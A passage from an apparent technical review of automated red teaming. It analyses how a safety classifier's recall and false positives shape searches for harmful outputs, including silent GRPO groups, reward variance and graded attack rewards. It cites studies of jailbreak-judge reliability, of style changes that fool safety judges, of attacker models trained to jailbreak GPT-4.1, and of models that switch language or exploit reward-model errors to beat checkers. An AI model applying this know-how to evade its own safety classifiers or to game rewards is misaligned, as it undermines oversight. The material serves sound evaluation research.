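The classifier's measured recall can even improve as this happens. If the harmful responses are split evenly between the two kinds at the start, recall is about 48%. Once 95% of them are of the familiar kind, recall is about 86%. The classifier hasn't changed, but the search now produces a smaller share of the kind it tends to miss.

Egashira and colleagues observed this in their arithmetic experiments. In one, the checker rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The model first stopped using the format, then learned almost as well as it did with a correct checker. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. The share of correct answers it rejected soon fell because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

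Egashira and colleagues class both cases as delays, which is fair for arithmetic, since a correct sum is equally correct in Chinese. The same adjustment does more damage in red teaming because testers want to know about every kind of failure. A search that abandons one kind misses failures they wanted to find, even if its success rate recovers completely.

### Random and systematic misses

There is a good argument that low recall only slows a search down. Suppose the target fails in 5% of attempts at a goal, and the classifier catches a random 6% of those failures. The search then has a 26% chance of flagging a real failure within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 1,000. With a perfect classifier, it would reach 95% after about 60 attempts, so low recall makes the search roughly seventeen times as long. Random misses also reduce the rewards of all attacks in the same proportion, so better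 attacks still get higher rewards.

Training experiments mostly support this. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers at random, training took longer but usually ended at a similar level. Gupta and Joshi note, however, that OLMo finished lower when the checker rejected half of the correct answers. They also describe a code-generation experiment in which Rad and colleagues compared random misses with random false positives at the same signal strength (recall minus false-positive rate). The model scored 16.0 when most errors were misses, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 with a correct checker.

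The argument fails if the misses depend on what the response is about or how it is written. If the classifier catches every failure on 6% of the goals and none on the rest, the average recall is still 6%. But after 1,000 attempts per goal, the search has found failures on only about 6% of the goals, and more attempts would not raise that figure. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about training. If a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the model gets no useful signal there and at best levels off.

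Checkers miss more correct answers in some subjects than in others. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, but that their recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) found that a rule-based checker rejected correct mathematical answers mainly because of differences in language, formatting and notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in the *TinyV* audit were correct. The effect on training was modest, as a model trained with these natural misses scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the researchers repaired them.

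Repeated attempts at one goal help less when the classifier's errors are correlated, because a classifier that misses one harmful answer to a request is then more likely to miss the next. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a checker's errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of that.

Misses are also more common on difficult material. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen language models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key. They sorted the problems into quarters by how often the models solved them. The judges accepted correct answers more reliably as the problems got easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. One verifier rejected 49.0% of the correct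 answers in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that the judges tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were judging. On hard problems, the judges' own answer was often wrong, and such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. A more capable judge helped a good deal on problems of medium difficulty but very little on the hard ones. Newer models would solve many of these problems, so their misses should fall on harder material.

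A safety classifier may face the same difficulty when the harm in a response depends on specialised knowledge. If it can't assess whether a technical answer would work, it could miss one that does, including some of the most serious failures. This is an inference from exam questions, though, and a classifier that checks only for compliance should be less affected because it doesn't have to assess whether the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues also counted any response with the right final answer as correct, so some of the rejected answers to the hardest problems may have been lucky guesses supported by bad reasoning.

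The style of a response can also hide harm from a classifier. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) compared the miss rates of four safety judges across response styles, and later work cites it as evidence that a change of style can fool such judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that a model may look robust only because its way of answering makes the judge miss failures. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of attempts, but the classifier catches 90% of one model's failures and 30% of the other's. The measured failure rates are then 9% and 3%, and a search against the second model gets a third of the reward for the same rate of success.

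### Four judges on the same responses

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured how much recall varies between judges of actual attacks. Gao used 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench's classifier, which cover many attacks and target models. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. By that standard, about 270 responses (45%) were harmful.

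Gao compared HarmBench's trained classifier with three general chat models. Each chat model received the same short grading prompt and answered yes or no. The table gives their precision and recall, and the number of flags and attack success rate those figures imply.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier (trained) | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
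| Phi-3.5-mini (prompted) | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (prompted) | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |
| Majority of human labels | | | 270 | 45% |

The attacks and the target models are the same in every row. A researcher who used the trained classifier would report that 53% of the attacks succeeded, and one who used the smallest chat model would report 3%. The general relation is

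reported success rate = true success rate × recall ÷ precision

so a judge overstates success if its recall is higher than its precision and understates it if its recall is lower. The trained classifier wrongly flagged about 52 harmless responses and missed only about seven harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged about three and missed about 223. Anyone who chose between the four on precision alone would pick Qwen2.5-7B, which misses five harmful responses out of six.

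Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This lowers the trained classifier's figure from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but lowers Qwen2.5-7B's only from 8.4% to 7.9%. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't account for low recall. Dividing by recall as well would give the right answer on these 596 responses, but it is risky on new ones. The recall of Qwen2.5-3B is estimated from only 16 correct flags, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.037 to 0.094. If that judge flagged 3% of a new set of responses with the same precision, the corrected success rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 73%. Correcting the total also doesn't recover the missed responses, and a search guided by this judge would already have moved away from them.

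In separate robustness tests, Gao found that the three prompted judges were much easier to mislead into missing harm than the trained classifier, though the classifier also often failed a stronger test.

The comparison probably overstates the trained classifier's performance, because the responses come from its own validation set. Its accuracy there was 90.1%, but *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that it agreed with human labels on only 78.3% of a different set of 200 attacks and responses. The agreement rate doesn't separate misses from false flags, but Mei and colleagues found in their comparison that the same classifier had a recall of 0.78 rather than 0.97.

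The prompted judges, however, may be better than they look here. They are small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune the grading prompt or test any leading commercial models. A badly placed threshold would also produce high precision with very low recall. Gao used each model's yes or no answer directly, so a lower threshold on the probability of "yes" might raise recall somewhat. But the wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because all three models had the same prompt and their recall still ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

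*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also found prompted judges inconsistent. It tested a plain prompted judge, run on several language models, against the human-labelled responses of StrongREJECT, of which 21% were successful attacks. The judge's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 depending on the model. Flagging every response would score 0.35. On this data, an F1 of 0.07 is possible only if recall is below about 0.2, however many harmless responses the judge flags, so at least one model missed four-fifths or more of the successful attacks.

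### Classifiers built for known harms

Developers train safety classifiers on examples of harm that somebody has already collected, and grading prompts describe harms that somebody has already thought of, so these classifiers may well miss new kinds of failure. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that automated red teaming adds little if a classifier can already recognise the failure, because developers can use that classifier to filter the training data or the model's outputs. That goes somewhat too far, because filters make mistakes and hostile users look for them, so it is still useful to know which inputs produce familiar harms. But a search rewarded by an existing classifier is worst at finding new kinds of failure, which are the ones testers most want to discover.

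Casper and colleagues propose an alternative with three steps. Testers first collect a varied sample of the target's outputs. People then label the sample, deciding as they go what should count as a failure, and train a classifier on the labels. Finally, a search uses the classifier as its reward. The researchers tried this on GPT-3 to find obviously false statements. Workers labelled 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of search with a classifier trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims.

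The search with the CREAK classifier failed. The classifier labeled 95% of the resulting outputs false, but they showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Most were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. The search with the new classifier instead produced statements about American politics that seemed to the researchers to involve common subjects of misinformation. This supports the case for building a classifier from the target's own outputs. But it provides little evidence about misses, because the CREAK classifier failed by flagging too much.

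The successful search is more informative about recall. On held-out examples, the new classifiers recognised only 44% of the statements that people labelled as false by common knowledge. Casper and colleagues said that accuracy was not important so long as the classifier gave a suitable reward. That is reasonable if the aim is only to find some falsehoods, but a tester who wants to know what kinds of falsehood the model produces also needs to know about the 56% that the classifiers missed. Two separate searches both ended up on Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia, and nobody measured which kinds of falsehood they missed.

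The political results give some reason to think that a classifier can lead a search beyond the kinds of examples it was trained on. The labelled falsehoods contained almost nothing about politics, so the search had moved well away from the training examples. Casper and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned something general about false statements. But an exploitable false positive could produce the same pattern, and they did not report human labels for the statements the search drew out.

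A direct test for blind spots would mean training two classifiers, one with examples of a particular harm and one without, and using each to guide the same search. People would then label samples of the responses from both searches, including unflagged ones. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. The claim that a classifier's blind spots hide whole kinds of failure from red teaming therefore rests on reasoning about how rewards work, experiments in mathematics and code, and the recall of safety judges on fixed sets of responses.

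Commonly reported measures would not reveal the problem either. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six: how quickly the search finds failures, how many of six threat categories the failures cover, how severe, reproducible and new they are, and how many are false positives. Experts audit a sample to estimate the false-positive rate, but none of the six measures counts misses. If the detector missed every failure in one threat category, the results would look the same as if the target were safe there.

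### What an empty search proves

Sometimes a search ends without a single confirmed failure, and it is tempting to conclude that the target is safe. How far that is justified depends on recall. Suppose the search draws N candidates independently from the same source, a share p of them are truly harmful and the classifier has recall r. The chance that it flags none of the harmful ones is

(1 − rp)^N

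The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p = 3 ÷ (N × r)

If a classifier flags none of 10,000 random candidates, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% with a perfect classifier, 0.06% with a recall of 0.5, and 0.5% with a recall of 0.06, which is roughly the recall of the weakest judge in Gao's comparison. Ten thousand attempts scored by that judge therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a person who recognised every failure would have a 95% chance of finding one within 600 attempts.

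A run with no flags at all is suspicious. Setting B wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, so 10,000 harmless responses should produce about ten false flags. The chance of getting none is about 0.005%. If no flags appear, either the false-positive rate is much lower than the testers believed or the classifier isn't scoring the responses properly.

The second explanation is common enough to be worth checking. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, found that testing tools routinely record an attack as failed when the scorer could not evaluate it. This can happen when a call returns an error, the provider blocks the response or the scorer doesn't support the format. The researchers confirmed the problem when they evaluated PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool. If a share u of the successful attacks can't be scored, a classifier with recall r has an effective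 recall of r × (1 − u). For example, if the recall is 0.5 and 40% of the successes can't be scored, the effective recall is 0.3, and the bound after 10,000 candidates rises from 0.06% to 0.1%.

The formula also assumes that recall is the same for every kind of harm. When recall varies, a search that produces no flags puts an upper bound only on the sum of each kind's frequency times its recall. A kind that the classifier never recognises could make up a tenth of responses without producing a flag. A cautious tester would therefore use the lowest recall among the kinds of harm in question rather than the average, but nobody can measure recall for a kind of harm they haven't thought of.

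The bound usually fails for an adaptive search because it requires independent draws from a fixed source. The one partial exception is a search with a yes-or-no reward that never receives a flag, which can happen even with a perfect classifier if failures are rare enough. With nothing to adapt to, the search keeps drawing from the source it started with, and the bound holds for that source. But the testers ran a search to learn about inputs that the starting source would rarely produce, and the bound doesn't cover those.

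If the reward is a graded score, or the classifier gives a few false flags along the way, the search moves towards responses that the classifier scores highly and away from any kind of harm that it scores low. The failure rate among the candidates then changes from round to round, so there is no single rate to put a limit on. The search may even be part of the reason for an empty result, if it started near a failure that the classifier missed and then moved away.

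The candidates in an adaptive search also resemble one another. Suppose 10,000 attempts are 200 near-identical versions of each of 50 ideas, and all versions of an idea get the same kind of response. The search has in effect made only 50 independent attempts, so even with perfect recall the upper bound is about 6%, 200 times the 0.03% from the simple formula.

*CART* (2026) describes an adaptive search, in which each test helps to choose the next. For every target with a fixed-prompt baseline, this search found more failures than replaying the fixed prompts did. The paper cautions that these results describe what the search methods discovered and do not estimate failure rates in real deployment. When an adaptive search finds no failures, that result is just as specific to the search and the classifier that guided it.

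## Why a search stalls when positives are rare

A search can test thousands of candidates and get hardly any flags, either because the target rarely produces the harmful behaviour or because the classifier misses most of it. The search receives the same long run of zeros in both cases.

Suppose two searches each test 10,000 candidates, and neither classifier makes any false positives. In the first search, the target gives 10 harmful responses and the classifier's recall is 0.5. In the second, the target gives 500 and the recall is 0.01. Both classifiers flag five responses. A perfect classifier would flag 10 in the first search and 500 in the second, so a tester needs to know which case applies before trying to improve the classifier. Reading 300 randomly chosen unflagged responses would usually distinguish the two cases, since about 15 would be harmful in the second search and probably none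 in the first.

Rarity is the harder cause to fix, because even a perfect classifier gives a search almost no guidance when failures are rare. Suppose one attack draws a flat refusal, and another draws an answer that begins to help but stops short of anything harmful. A perfect yes-or-no classifier labels both answers harmless, so both attacks score zero. A person would probably work on the second attack next, but the equal scores don't direct the search toward it.

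### How many candidates a true flag costs

In repeated sampling, each candidate produces a true flag with a probability equal to the base rate times the recall. The average number of candidates per true flag is therefore

1 ÷ (base rate × recall)

At a base rate of 0.1%, a search needs an average of 1,000 candidates to get its first true flag with a perfect classifier, about 1,100 with the permissive setting A, and 2,000 with the strict setting B. Some searches take much longer by chance. With setting B, one in twenty would still have no true flag after 6,000 candidates. Replacing setting B with a perfect classifier halves the average number of candidates needed, whereas a tenfold drop in the base rate multiplies it by ten.

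An evolutionary search starts no faster, because selection depends on differences in score and there are none until the first flag. For instance, the weighting that Perez and colleagues used to pick examples gives every question the same chance when all the scores are equal. The search can speed up quickly after the first true flag if rewrites of the successful prompt cause failures more often than fresh prompts do. With setting A, though, an average of about 22 false finds will have entered the archive before the first true one.

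### Silent groups

Rare positives are a bigger problem for reinforcement learning that scores candidates relative to a group. A candidate's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's spread plus a small constant, so every advantage is zero in a silent group, where all candidates get the same reward. *ExTra* (2026) proves that in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the standard form of this training, the part of the objective that depends on the reward then has a gradient of exactly zero, so it can't guide changes to the model. If the search also penalises drift from the starting model, only that penalty still has an effect, so keeping silent groups in the training batches may pull the model back towards its starting point.

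The constant added to the standard deviation matters when rewards differ only slightly. If a graded judge's scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing by 0.01 alone would turn scoring noise into full-sized advantages. Liu and colleagues add 0.1, which shrinks those advantages to about a tenth of that size. They also treat a group as uninformative when its standard deviation is below 0.001.

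If the classifier flags a share q of candidates, a group of K independent candidates is silent with probability

(1 − q)^K + q^K

The first term covers groups with no flags and the second covers groups in which every candidate is flagged. The table applies the formula to groups of twelve at a base rate of 0.1%.

| | Perfect classifier | Setting B | Setting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates flagged | 0.10% | 0.15% | 2.1% |
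| Silent groups | 98.8% | 98.2% | 78% |
| Groups with a flag, per 1,000 | 12 | 18 | 224 |
| Groups with a true flag, per 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Precision | 100% | 33% | 4% |

With a perfect classifier, 988 of every 1,000 groups give the search no signal. Setting A gives a signal in 224 groups, nearly nineteen times as many as the perfect classifier, but 213 of them contain only false flags, and about 96% of the flags themselves are false. The central difficulty in choosing a classifier to guide a search for rare failures is that an accurate one provides almost no signal, and most of the signal gained by using a more permissive one is wrong.

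Liu and colleagues trained with graded rewards for 50 rounds of four groups, or 200 groups in all. If the same run had used a perfect yes-or-no classifier and the base rate had stayed at 0.1%, it would have contained two or three informative groups on average, with a 9% chance of none. With setting A, about 45 groups would have contained a flag, but only about two of those would have contained a true positive.

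The advantage formula increases the effect of false flags because it gives the most weight to a flag that is alone in its group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage of a rewarded candidate, leaving out the constant, as the square root of the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded candidates in its group. In a group of twelve, the advantage is 1 when half the candidates earn the reward and 3.3 when only one does. When flags are rare, most of them are alone in their groups, so most false flags get the largest possible weight.

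Wang and colleagues studied lucky guesses in mathematics, which are rewarded without sound reasoning, much as a false positive is rewarded even though the output is harmless. They replaced the formula with a fixed weight for every correct answer and trained a model with half a billion parameters. On four benchmarks whose answers come from a small set, where a guess is more likely to be right, its average score was 43.1%, compared with 38.5% under the usual formula. On four benchmarks with open answers, the scores were almost equal, at 30.1% and 30.0%. This pattern fits their explanation, but DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the group-based weights, came within 0.4 points of their method over all eight benchmarks. The extra weight on rare successes may therefore account for only part of the gain.

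If setting A's errors are random, its false flags favour no particular kind of attack and cancel out over time, but they still make real differences between attacks harder to detect. Suppose one style of attack makes the target fail in 0.1% of attempts and another in 0.2%. A tester would need about 12,000 candidates of each style with a perfect classifier, 56,000 with setting B and 216,000 with setting A for the expected difference in flag rates to reach two standard errors. Setting A gives a signal in twelve times as many groups as setting B, yet it needs almost four times as many candidates to identify the better attack. If its errors are exploitable, more candidates only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong answer.

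Harmful goals also differ in difficulty, and the training signal comes mostly from the easy ones. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that with a yes-or-no reward, the group gradient is largest at a success rate of one half. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. This is less welcome in red teaming than in mathematics. Suppose the target fails half the time on one goal in a list of 100, and in 0.1% of attempts on each of the other 99. With a perfect classifier, one pass through the list yields about one informative group from the easy goal and 1.2 from all the others together. Nearly half the training signal then comes from a weakness that a tester would probably have found within two or three attempts.

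In practice, a search can get no learning signal at all. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Climbing the Hill* that two existing reinforcement-learning methods, trained directly against two recent OpenAI models, had a 0% success rate on a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. They attribute this to groups of attempts that all earned zero reward. An attacking model trained in a different way later succeeded within ten attempts on 94% of the test cases for one target and 45% for the other. Both targets were therefore vulnerable, but the untrained attacker succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes.

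### When an accurate reward barely varies

A silent group is the extreme case of a reward that doesn't vary enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the general problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, for chat models trained on a reward model's scores. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to everything the model in training is likely to write. Reward variance measures this spread. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn from the model in training.

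Their main theorem sets a minimum training time. For the average reward to rise by a fixed amount, training must last at least a time proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start. The bound holds whether one tracks the reward used in training or the true reward. Low variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could in principle grow quickly. The proof therefore also shows that the higher derivatives are small, which keeps the model close to where it started. The theorem assumes that the model produces its probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do, that training moves in infinitely small steps, and that it follows the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples. Nothing in it depends on where the reward comes from, so it should cover an attacking model rewarded by a classifier.

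For a yes-or-no reward, the variance is q(1 − q), where q is again the share of candidates flagged. A perfect classifier at a base rate of 0.1% gives a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 when it flags half the candidates, so the minimum time is about six times as long. A real search does much worse because it estimates the gradient from samples, and with groups of twelve, 98.8% of the groups contribute nothing to the estimate. The bound also doesn't distinguish useful variance from useless variance, so high variance doesn't guarantee progress. Setting A has about twenty times the variance of a perfect classifier, but nearly all of it comes from false flags.

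A second theorem concerns a simplified model in which each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. It shows that, from any starting point, training on some perfectly accurate reward raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training on some almost wholly inaccurate reward raises it fast. The inaccurate reward works by giving a high score to one good answer and much lower scores to the rest. The guaranteed training time is still inversely proportional to the probability that the model gives that answer at the start, so spreading out the scores does not remove the delay when the good answer is rare.

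To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several rewards. They used an existing reward model as the true reward, in place of actual human preferences. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on the same scale. The table shows the true reward, the squeezed version and the two extremes among the five.

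| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on answers from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The true reward rose more slowly when the model trained on the squeezed scores than when it trained on the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one inaccurate reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate and nearly flat,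 so the negative sign partly reflects the design. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and could fall as the model exploited their errors.

A second experiment in the same study closely parallels setting A. It used four public reward models and several language models. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model differed between language models because variance depends on what the language model tends to write. By the same reasoning, a classifier that guided a search well against a weak target may give almost no signal against a strong one.

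Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't help. It increases the variance but amplifies the sampling noise just as much, and in preliminary experiments it did not change the trends. In a silent group, the zeros would stay zeros. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it involves no training. If a search draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice in that case.

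### How often groups are silent in practice

Measurements of silent groups in red teaming are hard to find, but Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) counted them in a different task in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small language model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find passages containing the answer. Before training, they sampled a group of eight rewrites for each question and scored the same search results with several rewards. A reward that checked only whether the results contained the answer differed among the eight rewrites in just 6.5% of groups. A reward with several steps differed in 17.5% of groups, and more finely graded scores differed in 41% to 45%.

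Most of these groups gave no signal because every rewrite succeeded, whereas in red teaming the usual reason is that every attempt fails. The rewrites all failed in 18.3% of groups and all succeeded in about 75%. Uniform results give no signal in either case, but the 6.5% of groups with mixed results is not an estimate of the share that a search for rare failures would produce.

The measurement does show that an average success rate can badly understate how many groups are silent. With prompting alone, rewrites succeeded on about 81% of questions. If each rewrite had succeeded independently with that probability, only about 18% of groups of eight would have been silent, but 93.5% were. Most questions were evidently so easy or so hard that all eight rewrites succeeded or all eight failed. Red-teaming goals probably vary in difficulty in the same way. Suppose the target fails in 10% of attempts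 on one goal in 100 and never fails on the rest, which gives a base rate of 0.1%. With a perfect classifier, 0.7% of groups of twelve would be informative, compared with 1.2% if every goal had the same 0.1% failure rate.

Bansal and colleagues also found that giving more groups a signal was not enough by itself. The model trained on the hit-or-miss reward put an answer among the top three results for 68.0% of questions, almost the same as prompting alone (67.9%). A graded reward based only on the search results gave a signal in 41.4% of groups and raised the figure to 71.9%, but searching with the original question did equally well. Adding scores from a rubric based on expert judgements raised the figure to 74.0%, although the share of groups with a signal rose by only about three points. A tester who monitored only that share would hardly notice the difference between the last two rewards.

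Some evidence links groups of total failures to poor learning. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. But a better model has fewer problems that it always fails, so this correlation would appear even if these groups did no harm.

### Whether more sampling is enough

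If the goal is to find a single failure, making more attempts is largely the right response to rare positives. A behaviour with a base rate of 0.1% needs one or two thousand candidates on average, which is a small job for an automated system.

Much rarer behaviours matter too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) point out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour seen once in a million responses would probably not appear in such an evaluation, but would occur about a thousand times in every billion responses. They also found that many queries that look safe have a small but real chance of producing the harmful behaviour. The obvious way to measure that chance is repeated sampling, which they say takes a lot of computation. Their method forecasts the risk from far fewer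 queries.

If one candidate in a million is positive, getting one true flag takes about 1.1 million candidates with setting A and 2 million with setting B. Liu and colleagues measured a median of 3.6 seconds per call for a large judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, on one checking task. At that speed, a single stream would take 46 days with setting A and 83 with setting B. A hundred parallel streams would take less than a day, not counting the time the target needs to respond, so computing time makes the search more expensive but hardly prevents it.

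False flags are a more serious obstacle. For each true flag, setting A would produce about 22,000 false ones and setting B about 2,000. At a minute each, checking them would take a person about 370 hours at setting A and 33 hours at setting B. At setting B's recall, half the flags would be true only if the false-positive rate were about one in two million. Showing that the rate is that low would require testing the classifier on about six million harmless responses without a single flag.

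For reinforcement learning, more sampling usually means larger groups. With a perfect classifier, a group needs about 700 candidates to have a 50% chance of containing a success at a base rate of 0.1%, and about 700,000 at a base rate of one in a million. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected number of attempts per success as 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Larger groups gather the same number of successes into fewer updates without reducing the number of attempts each success takes.

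Setlur and colleagues studied mathematics problems that a model almost never solved in 512 attempts. They obtained correct answers by sampling until one appeared, which supports sampling for longer. But they also prove that on some tasks, a standard form of reinforcement learning makes almost no progress unless the number of samples approaches e^H, where H is the length of the answer in tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is about 10^43 samples. This is a worst case, and an attacking model that already writes sensible text should do far better, but the result rules out any general guarantee that enough sampling will work.

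The best argument for more sampling is that the first success may take the most attempts. Suppose a perfect classifier guides the search, the base rate starts at one in a million and each success doubles it. The second success then takes half as many attempts as the first and the third takes a quarter as many, so reaching a high success rate takes about 2 million attempts in total. If each success raises the base rate by only 10%, the total is about 11 million. Both are feasible for a well-funded laboratory with a fast target and a fast classifier. With setting A and groups of twelve, however, about 22,000 false flags would come before the first true one. About four in five of them would be alone in their groups and so carry the largest weight.

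## Ways to give the search a finer signal

With a yes-or-no reward, an attack that almost works gets the same zero as one that the target flatly refuses. Testers can distinguish them by grading responses, by rewarding progress within a conversation, by calculating how likely the target is to give a harmful response that it hasn't yet given, or by treating a rare event as a chain of more common ones. All of these methods help the search compare unsuccessful attacks, but they can also reward something other than harm.

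### Graded scores

To produce a graded score, a judge model rates the response on several criteria and a formula combines the ratings into one number. The formula determines which kinds of partial success score above zero, so changing it can redirect the search even when the ratings stay the same.

The judge in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a study from Microsoft, is GPT-4.1. It gives whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 for how well the response matches the goal (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

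a × (c + d) ÷ 200

Because the formula multiplies by *a*, a response that ignores the goal scores zero, however harmful it is. Without a rule like this, a search can score well on general unsafe content while meeting none of its goals, as the attacking model of Beutel and colleagues did. The table compares the formula with a plain average and with a product of all three ratings, using made-up ratings for five responses.

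| Response | a, c, d | Average | a × (c + d) ÷ 200 | a × c × d ÷ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0, 0, 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong goal, harmful, detailed | 0, 9, 9 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Right goal, harmless, detailed | 10, 0, 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right goal, harmful, vague | 10, 6, 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Right goal, harmful, detailed | 10, 9, 9 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Averaging the three ratings gives a harmful answer to the wrong goal the same score as a vague, harmful answer to the right one. The study's formula gives any answer to the wrong goal a score of zero. But because it adds c and d, a relevant and detailed answer with no harmful content still scores 0.50, more than the vague, harmful one. Multiplying all three ratings would fix this, but every relevant answer that isn't yet harmful would then score zero, so the search would lose part of its finer signal.

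Testers need to keep the graded reward separate from the definition of success. *Learning to Attack and Defend* ends a training conversation early once the reward exceeds 0.9, which requires a score of 10 for the goal and a combined score of at least 19 for harm and detail, but it reports success rates from HarmBench's classifier. Counting every positive reward as a success would turn partial credit into false positives. Suppose 20% of attempts earn 0.5 for relevant but harmless answers, 1% earn 0.95 for real failures, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is about 0.11, but the success rate is 1%.

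The same study also rewards the attack prompt itself, whatever the target answers. GPT-4.1 rates each prompt for faithfulness to the goal, adherence to the attacking model's instructions and fluency, and the result has half the weight of the attack reward. Training normalises the two scores separately within each group, so a group in which the target refuses every attack can still provide a signal. The attacking model learns from such a group how to write fluent, relevant prompts, which may have little to do with what makes the target fail.

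Attacking models trained this way succeeded far more often. One based on Qwen3.5-9B went from a 0.5% success rate to 71% against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench's standard requests. The grading's contribution to this gain is unclear because the study doesn't compare its graded reward with a yes-or-no one. The untrained model also tended to censor its own attacks, but training with an extra reward for its reasoning overcame this after about ten steps.

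Even with grading, the search settled on a few ways of framing its attacks. A training bonus for less predictable wording made the attacks slightly more diverse but lowered the success rate on another set of requests from 84% to 73%. The researchers attribute the narrowing to the reward, which reinforces whatever framing works reliably and does not encourage trying others.

A graded score is also little use if attacks can't earn even the lowest score above zero. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, rewarded attacking models with a judge's score from 0 to 100 and counted only 100 as success. The judge gave no credit for not refusing or for general discussion of the subject, and the researchers chose behaviours that thousands of earlier attempts had failed to draw out. Training directly on this score succeeded in only one of twelve combinations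 of target and behaviour, probably because the attacks scored zero almost every time.

AMIS, a method presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, revises the scoring rule during the search, whereas testers normally fix it beforehand. An inner loop improves the prompts using a fixed scoring template. An outer loop then rewrites the template so that its scores agree better with yes-or-no verdicts on which attacks succeeded. This guards against a template that rewards something unrelated to success, because its scores would agree poorly with the verdicts.

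However, the revised template inherits any errors in the verdicts. If the classifier behind them misses a kind of harm, a template that also gives that harm a low score will look better calibrated. The outer loop also needs some successful attempts. When every attempt has failed, a template that gives every response the lowest score agrees perfectly with the verdicts but is useless to the search.

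### Rewards for intermediate stages

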